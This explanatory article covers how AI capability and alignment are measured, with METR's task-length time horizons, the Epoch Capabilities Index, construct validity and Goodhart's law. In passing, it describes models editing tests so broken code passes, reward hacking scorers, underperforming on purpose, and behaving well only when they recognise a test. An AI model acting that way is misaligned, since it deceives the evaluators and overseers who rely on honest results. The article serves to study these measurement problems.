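# Indicators of AI capability and alignment, and what goes wrong when they are used as targets and refined

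## What AI indicators measure and why people track them

AI indicators are measurements that people track over time to judge how capable AI systems are becoming, or whether those systems do what their developers and users intend. Common examples are scores on sets of test questions, the length of the tasks a model can finish, and counts of reported incidents. Companies that build AI use indicators to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, governments use them to write and apply rules, and forecasters use them to predict how AI will develop. People usually care about these numbers because they stand in for something else, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from the gap between the two.

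### Constructs, proxies and benchmarks

Suppose a company wants to know how good its new model is at software engineering. This skill is a *construct*, something one wants to know about but cannot observe directly. The company can observe how the model does on particular tasks, so it collects 200 bugs from real software projects, writes automated tests that only a working repair should pass, and asks the model to repair each bug. The model's repairs pass for 130 of the 200 bugs, a score of 65%. The fixed set of bugs and the scoring rule together form a *benchmark*. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the skill. If the company runs the same benchmark on every model it builds and plots the scores by date, it has an *indicator* of progress in software engineering skill.

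A proxy can overstate or understate the construct it is meant to measure. A repair may pass every test and still be so tangled that the project's maintainers would reject it. A sound repair may fail because a test requires one exact wording of an error message. The model may also have read the finished repairs during training, in which case part of the 65% comes from memory.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks each of 445 published benchmarks for language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, also called the construct, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics set, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks,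 so most scores are only an indirect measure of how well a model does the work people want done.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) complains that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. Users and policymakers care less about a model's score on one mathematics test than about whether it can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file a tax return or price insurance. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure reflects its construct, the trait it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, which has long had to measure traits that can't be observed directly.

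### Capability and alignment

Capability is what a model can do, and alignment is whether what it tends to do matches what its developers and users intend. For example, a model told to make a program's tests pass might repair the program, or it might edit the tests so that the broken program passes. A model that edits the tests may well be an excellent programmer, but it isn't doing what the user intended.

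Capability is easier to establish than alignment because success at a task is direct evidence of the ability. A model that fixes a bug it has never seen can fix similar bugs. Failure is weaker evidence, since the model may have had poor instructions or underperformed on purpose, so a capability test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Alignment concerns everything the model does, including tasks nobody monitors, but good behavior on a test is direct evidence only about behavior on that test.

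Part of the problem is ordinary sampling error, which a bigger test fixes. If a model misbehaves at random in one job out of every 1,000, the chance that 200 test jobs show no misbehavior is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

A bigger test does not help if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves well only then. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Let *r* be the share of ordinary jobs in which the model misbehaves and *q* the share of test jobs that it recognises as tests. If it always behaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise acts as usual, the misbehaviour rate that testers measure is

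*m* = *r* × (1 − *q*).

With *r* at 2% and *q* at 90%, testers measure 0.2%. Now suppose the company trains a successor that misbehaves just as often in ordinary use but recognises 99% of tests. Testers measure 0.02%, a tenfold improvement in the indicator with no change in conduct. To correct the figure, testers would need to know *q*, which is also hard to measure and may well rise as models get better at recognising their situation.

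In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal for tracking how far AI is taking over AI research, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also suggest that capability research could advance faster than safety research because better capability scores are easier to see. If AI systems try to hide misbehaviour, researchers may struggle to tell whether safety is improving, and work whose results are hard to measure may be harder to speed up.

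Measuring alignment is also difficult because people disagree about what some of the terms mean. Bean and colleagues found that alignment benchmarks often aim at contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Data is scarcer too, because companies mostly do not publish results on responsible conduct the way they do on performance, according to *Can AI governance catch up to innovation*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An annual AI index therefore relied on incident databases, which held 233 reports for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The count alone is not enough to tell whether this 55% rise reflects worse conduct, wider use of AI or more diligent reporting.

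### Leading and lagging indicators

A *leading* indicator changes before the event of interest, and a *lagging* indicator changes after it. Incident reports lag because people file them after the harm has happened. Benchmark scores can lead because a model will usually pass coding tests before a company reorganises its engineering around it.

Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the event it is compared with, and people who don't name the event can contradict each other. Chan and colleagues treat capability tests as leading indicators of whether AI *could* automate AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists performance on the same kind of test among lagging proxies for how much AI *has* automated it. Both can be right, because a test score comes after the training that made it possible to hand the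 work over to AI, but before a laboratory does so.

Even then, a leading indicator may not come first. Bodkin and colleagues point out that laboratories use their strongest models internally before releasing them. An outsider who sees only the scores published at release may therefore see the indicator after the change it might have predicted.

Lagging indicators have the advantage of recording something that has already happened. A leading indicator is only as good as the assumed link between it and the event it is meant to predict. For AI research that link is uncertain. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how directly benchmark gains turn into productivity when a model is used in a real workplace, with all its frictions.

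### What people use indicators for

The oldest use of AI indicators is forecasting. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides a typical example: models succeeded at fewer than 5% of software tasks that last about an hour in late 2023, and at more than 40% by 2025. Forecasters can extend this trend and debate whether it will hold.

Indicators can also trigger safety measures. A developer or a legislature fixes a level in advance and commits to adding safeguards, restricting access or pausing work when a model reaches it. Deciding early is attractive because nobody then has to win the argument from scratch when a valuable product is waiting. In practice the levels are often vague or missing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies, found that the safety frameworks of the leading developers sometimes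 lack quantitative thresholds. It urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their own research AI now does, but Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither has proposed a level at which limits would take effect.

Reluctance may explain some of this, but setting a trigger is also difficult because it requires a number, and that number is a proxy for the risk. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract risk that prompted it.

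Computer export controls show how such a proxy can become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. As computers got faster, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* treats the episode as a case of "governance misspecification", in which a legal term starts as a reasonable proxy for a law's purpose but matches it less well over time.

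People also track indicators to judge whether safety work is keeping pace with capability. The order in which abilities arrive can matter more than the overall speed. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI that predicts when and how attackers might use them. At any given level of danger, defenders will be better prepared if the forecasting is easier to automate than the weapons work, and worse prepared if it is harder. They advise companies to test research ability and survey staff separately for safety research and capabilities research, and to compare the results. Seeing both measures rise together is poor reassurance if the safety measure partly reflects a model's skill at recognising tests.

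### From lists of milestones to canaries

Before anyone tracked AI indicators regularly, researchers listed milestones and asked experts when AI would reach them. One survey asked when AI would pass third grade and when it would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Others asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which one survey defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

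*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) argues that these surveys are of limited help to decision-makers, because the experts disagreed widely about dates and their answers didn't show why they disagreed or what would change their minds. It also criticizes projects that measured current progress for tracking many quantities with little systematic thought about which ones mattered most for governance.

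They proposed looking for "canaries", a name others had already used for early signs of advanced AI, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. The method starts with an event of concern. Experts from several disciplines list the milestones on the way to it, each within their own expertise. Machine-learning researchers, for example, describe the limits of their methods, and psychologists describe human capacities that machines seem to lack. The group then draws a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. A canary is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or one that must be reached before something important can follow. Progress on a canary is a warning that other advances have become more likely.

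For a trial, Cremer and Whittlestone took interviews with 25 experts about what kept current methods from matching an average adult at economically relevant tasks. They drew the graph themselves, and called it far from definitive. In one chain, handling abstract concepts comes before accounting for things one cannot see, which comes before reasoning about causes. Three candidates emerged:

- representations that keep the separate features of an input apart, so that a system can recombine them;
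- flexible memory, which lets a system store knowledge, reuse it and revise it;
- the ability to posit unobservables, such as number or intention, that are not among the visual features of a scene.

All three are constructs in the sense above, so anyone who wanted to watch for them would still have to build a benchmark. The method has other weaknesses, several of which its inventors raised. People relying on a mistaken graph would watch for the wrong things. Developers might use a good one as a research agenda, which would speed up the event it was meant to anticipate. The warning is also of little use if the later milestones follow within weeks. The inventors replied that the realistic alternative is ad hoc guessing by individual scholars, which they expected to go wrong more often. They also favoured a low bar for what counts as a canary, because they considered some wasted monitoring a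 smaller mistake than a missed warning.

### Goodhart's law

An indicator can become unreliable once people steer by it instead of only watching it. The best-known statement of this problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, and by 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart described the British experience in a 1975 paper, later reprinted as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

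The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *'Improving ratings'* examined the auditing of British universities. It differs slightly from Goodhart's, which concerns a relationship between quantities that can fail without anyone cheating. Strathern's version brings to mind people who learn what the auditors count and supply more of it. This is closer to the view of the social scientist Donald Campbell, and *Building less-flawed metrics* suggests that he had the idea before Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four forms by how the link between goal and proxy breaks.

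AI development is vulnerable to Goodhart's law because training adjusts a model step by step to improve a number, and developers then keep the versions that score best. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the effect matters more when more power goes into optimising the proxy, and that AI greatly increases that power.

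## Capability measured by the length of tasks AI can finish

To track the trend in hour-long software tasks, the AI Security Institute sorts tasks by how long they take a person. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, built an indicator on the same idea. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

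Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure because a single benchmark covers too narrow a range of ability, and is either too hard for weak models or soon too easy for their successors. The time a task takes people can be used to measure both weak and strong models, and most people have a feel for what an hour's work is. The resulting graph became famous, and the *New York Times* compared it with Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that Moore's law counts physical things, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that other people can criticise and improve.

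### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues first collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. A scoring program marks every task automatically.

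By 2026 METR's suite had grown to 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. A model tends to perform similarly on all the tasks in a family, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR then hires skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, because two is twice one and half of four.) Failed attempts do not count. Leaving aside the tasks that take seconds, only 286 of the 558 attempts in the original study succeeded.

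METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate of how long each one takes. Timings are scarcest for the long tasks that matter most for current models. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Next the model attempts the tasks inside a program that lets it run commands and edit files. METR adjusts this set-up on a small development set before the real test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports six independent runs per task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for *reward hacks*, in which a model passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work.

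METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the successes and failures:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the model's chance of success at it. The fitting procedure finds *h* and *b*. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e*ᵇ*, so a larger slope *b* means success falls off faster as tasks get longer.

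If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, a 2-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. A 32-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is 12%. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives an 80% horizon of *h*/2^((ln 4)/*b*), which here is 8/2.6, or about 3 hours.

Real curves are flatter than this one. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.6. The two slopes give quite different pictures of a model whose 50% horizon is 8 hours in both cases:

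| | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-hour tasks | 88% | 77% |
| Success on 32-hour tasks | 12% | 23% |
| 80% horizon | 3.1 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 99% horizon | 20 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

The bottom row helps explain why METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a slightly different slope or a few broken tasks would change the estimate a lot.

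Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. METR doesn't use release dates to fit the curves, so the method does not force the line to be straight. Across 13 models released from 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best, reached about 50 minutes.

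### Common misreadings

The eight hours in an eight-hour horizon are a person's working time, which METR uses only to grade how hard the task is. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work unattended for eight hours. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look fewer things up.

Models often succeed every time or fail every time at a given task, even when its length is close to their 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. All of a model's runs at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly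 60% they would expect if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. So a model that fails a two-hour task will often fail it again, and the time a task takes humans explains only part of its difficulty for that model.

METR also uses "long" to mean that a task can't be split into short, independent pieces. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

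The skilled person in the definition is more like a freelancer or a new hire than an established employee. On a small set of changes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a job that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer 27 to 96 minutes. A manager who takes "eight hours" to mean a day's work by an experienced colleague would therefore greatly overestimate the amount of work involved.

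Finally, a time horizon applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but different absolute levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, treats its results as summaries of one benchmark that depend on which people set the baseline. It also treats the logistic curve as a convenient fit that isn't derived from a theory of how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder problems.

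### The update of November 2026

By early 2026 METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. In January Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called such forecasts much too conservative, because METR had already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and the lengths of many of those were guesses, so METR could hardly tell a very good model from an even better one. In May METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

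METR released harder tasks and new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier doubling time of seven months.

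If the February figure of 12 hours had been right, nine months of growth at the new rate would have produced about 68 hours by November. Either the February figure was too high, which is possible given its wide interval, or the new tasks are harder for their length than the old ones. Results from the old and new suites both show rapid growth, but they can't be combined into one precise series.

Kwa and colleagues projected that the 50% horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. At the faster pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to 167 hours in 2.6 doublings, reaching one working month in September 2027.

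The other part of the update concerns work that a program can't score. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, but do less well on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of these judgement tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the other, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, although its staff considered none of the designs useful.

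How developers train models is one likely reason for the difference. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to successful ones. This works well when a computer can check the answer immediately, but it is harder to apply to questions such as which research direction to pursue, where success is vague or takes months to confirm.

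The same feature makes progress on judgement tasks hard to measure. People have to read and grade each piece of work, and the grades have no natural unit. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is an improvement, but nobody can say how many doublings it equals. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative evaluations, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

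### How far reanalysis moves the numbers

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on one or two successful attempts or on a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the confidence intervals on the horizons widened by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, since the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people had the largest effect. It moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, enough to turn 10 hours into 4.3 or 23.

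The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and for most of these errors arithmetic explains why. If every task really takes *c* times as long as METR estimates, every horizon is also *c* times as long. Each point on the logarithmic scale then rises by log₂ *c*, so the slope of the line stays the same. Such an error shifts the date at which a model reaches a given level, and the shift is smaller when growth is faster. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by a little over four months, and a tenfold error shifts it by about a year.

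An error that grows with task length would not cancel in this way. For example, ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data could not test. If so, the long tasks would take a typical professional even longer than METR's figures indicate, and horizons would be growing faster than the graph shows.

Nguyen and Fithian tested a different assumption. The logistic formula implies that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all the models. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI.

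Suppose, to exaggerate the effect on horizons, that all tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were equally hard. A model that solved 49% of them would have a horizon of 2 minutes, because that is where its success rate would drop below 50%. A model that solved 51% would have a horizon of at least 30 minutes. METR's graph would show an increase of nearly four doublings, although success on these tasks had risen by only two percentage points. In the real data, difficulty isn't perfectly constant over this range, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

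To test whether their curves were better and not just more flexible, they fitted the curves to some families of tasks and predicted success on the rest. Both versions beat a straight-line fit on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of those models the new estimate fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

This damages the middle of the graph much more than the rest. The best models had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so the flat stretch has no direct effect on the horizons of models released since. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's points. METR's straight-line method may therefore track software ability rather well, even if some of its values in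 minutes are misleading. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond 30 hours, and another flat stretch there would look like a sudden leap in ability.

METR (2026) reports that its results became more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models approached the limits of the old tasks. Correcting a mistake in regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values, cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

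Another METR note, METR (2026), acknowledges that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because the formula has only two adjustable numbers. If a model gets better at very long tasks and stays the same on short ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the model's 80% horizon. For example, *h* might rise from 8 to 10 hours while *b* falls from 1 to 0.6. The 80% horizon would then drop from about 3 hours to 2, even though the model had not become worse at any task.

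Forecasting is the least reliable use of the data. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis, fits four reasonable growth curves to METR's results. All four match past results about equally well but give very different forecasts. The September 2027 date above assumes one possible curve, the plain exponential.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Statistical refinements don't address the most common objection, which is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Each is self-contained, has clear instructions and ends in something that a program can score. Much paid work has none of these features. People have to find out what a client wants, wait for colleagues, and produce something that others will accept. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people who share the graph often imply, or openly say, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge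 workers. Developers can also train a model on any task that a program can score, so horizons may be growing fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

METR agrees with much of this. It says that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, and calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour. METR also produced some of the evidence for the objection. For its *Research Update* (2025), it gave an AI agent real issues from open-source software projects, after checking by hand that the issue descriptions didn't depend on private knowledge. Performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

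A defence of the measure is that its trend may carry over to more realistic work, even if the time horizons themselves do not. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources are limited or the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. Growth in other fields also supports this defence. If realism lowers time horizons by a constant factor without slowing their growth, performance on untidy work will follow the benchmark after some delay.

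The critic replies, in a comment at Transformer, that the other fields are poor corroboration because many of their human times are also guesses, the tasks are no more realistic, and the leading laboratories tune their models for all of those benchmarks. Measurements that share a fault can agree and still be wrong. The messiness result is harder to dismiss this way, but it compares METR's tasks with one another, and even the messiest of them was scored by a program.

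*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on research tasks that their own staff wanted done. For the best models of September 2026, Naam estimates a benchmark 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The companies' figures work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The gap is smaller when Naam compares each company's figure with the same model's estimated benchmark horizon, but that horizon is still 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

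These ratios need some caution because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, rather than from a METR measurement. It is also an 80% horizon, the kind that METR's formula estimates least precisely.

The human times may differ too. If OpenAI's figures reflect how long its own experienced staff would take, the contractor effect alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Naam also discusses impossible tasks in an addendum. METR confirmed that people could do every task in its original suite, but a real to-do list contains some jobs that nobody could finish as described. If 15% of the jobs were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which, with *b* at 0.6, would shorten the horizon by another factor of five. The 15% is an invented figure, but the two effects together could explain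 a 33-fold gap even if both sets of measurements are right.

They could not explain a widening gap, and Naam argues that the gap is widening: from June to October 2026, OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's graph would predict. The data cover only four months at one company, and staff may give a model different work as they come to trust it with harder jobs. If the gap stays at a factor of 33, the horizon for real research work is about five doublings behind the benchmark, or 18 months at the current pace. If the gap keeps widening, adding a fixed delay to METR's trend will not predict when models reach the same horizon in the workplace.

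## Scores that combine many tests into one scale

METR has to pay people to attempt its tasks to measure how long they take, and most benchmarks don't include such timings. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from which Naam derived benchmark horizons, uses only test scores. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model, according to its *Overview*, so that people can compare models released years apart.

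### Why one benchmark cannot show a long trend

A benchmark distinguishes between models only when their scores are in the middle of its range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, gives examples from both ends. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. OpenAI's much later models o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an early test of common sense.

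The second condition is *saturation*, in which the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. A graph of scores on one benchmark therefore stays flat near zero, climbs for a while and goes flat again. Someone who saw only the last part might think that AI had stopped improving.

Moving to a harder benchmark makes the differences between models visible again but interrupts the record of progress over time. If last year's best model scored 95% on the old test and this year's best scores 40% on the new one, the two scores can't be compared unless some models have been tested on both.

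### How the index joins the tests

Schools face the same problem when pupils sit different exams. The usual solution is an *item response model*, a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, on one scale. Ho and colleagues treat each AI model as a pupil and each whole benchmark as a single question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the benchmark's slope. This is the same S-shaped curve that METR fits to its tasks, but the difficulty is estimated from the scores instead of from human working time. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

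With *a* = 1, two models of ability 4 and 5 would score as follows:

| | Test of difficulty 1 | Test of difficulty 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model of ability 4 | 95% | 38% |
| Model of ability 5 | 98% | 62% |

The models are one unit apart in both columns. That unit corresponds to a gap of three percentage points on the easy test, which a few badly worded questions could hide, and 24 percentage points on the hard test.

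The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes the difficulty level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's present scale. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. A steep benchmark is good at distinguishing models of similar ability, but scores on it soon approach the maximum.

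Researchers have to estimate these quantities, and they can do so because some models have taken several tests. Suppose two tests each have a slope of 1. An old model has taken only the easy test, a new model has taken only the hard one, and both scored 50%. A third model has taken both tests, scoring 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. By the formula, those scores put the third model 2 units above the easy test and 2 units below the hard test. The hard test is therefore 4 units harder than the easy one, and the new model is 4 units more able than the old one, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that the old model would score about 2% on the hard test.

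Real scores never agree this neatly, and the slopes are unknown too, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the observed ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to estimate 255 quantities: the abilities of 179 models, and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer results because they had too little overlap with the rest. Epoch AI's current method also gives a range of plausible values for each model, and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

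The search does not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale puts the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. The two models scored 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 points on the current one. Since the zero is arbitrary, a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than a score of 130.

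A single number predicts a model's benchmark scores fairly well, though it can't describe everything the model can do. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on average. Some of the prediction errors are similar across models from the same company. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern.

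Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, meaning that its mathematics results are what one would expect from a model with an overall score of 160. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that these scores can't be used to assess long-term progress in different domains, because the fitting method keeps them comparable with the general scale.

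### The record and the trend

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November 2026, above the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates the trend by fitting straight lines to the scores of models that set a record when they came out. It separates reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, from non-reasoning models. The record for non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the overall record has risen by about 14 points a year. At that pace, the best model goes from 19% to 81% in a year on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, which helps explain why models approach the maximum score on steep benchmarks so quickly.

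Extending the line to the week Claude Fable 5.2 appeared gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. The new record is about five months ahead of the line, but it is at the edge of the range of ordinary scatter under Epoch AI's method, so this one model is not enough to establish a new trend.

Small differences between models mean even less. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 set the record with 162.5 points, 0.8 more than GPT-5.5 Pro, but the 90% interval around each score was about six points wide.

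A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Weighted averages

A simpler way to combine tests is to average them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the best-known such index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Version 5.0 has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25% of the total. AA-Briefcase, which has 91 knowledge-work tasks, counts for 15%, as does AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions. Two thirds of the AA-Omniscience weight is for correct answers and one third is for avoiding made-up ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has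 the highest score of 74 models, 65, and the median score is 40, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

These weights reflect a judgement about what matters, and they can decide which model ranks first. For example, suppose model A scores 80 in coding and 50 in the other three categories, while model B scores 58 in all four. With equal weights, B leads by 58 to 57.5. If coding counts for 40% and the others for 20% each, A leads by 62 to 58. Neither set of weights is a mistake, but a company that mostly wants programming help should prefer the one that favours coding.

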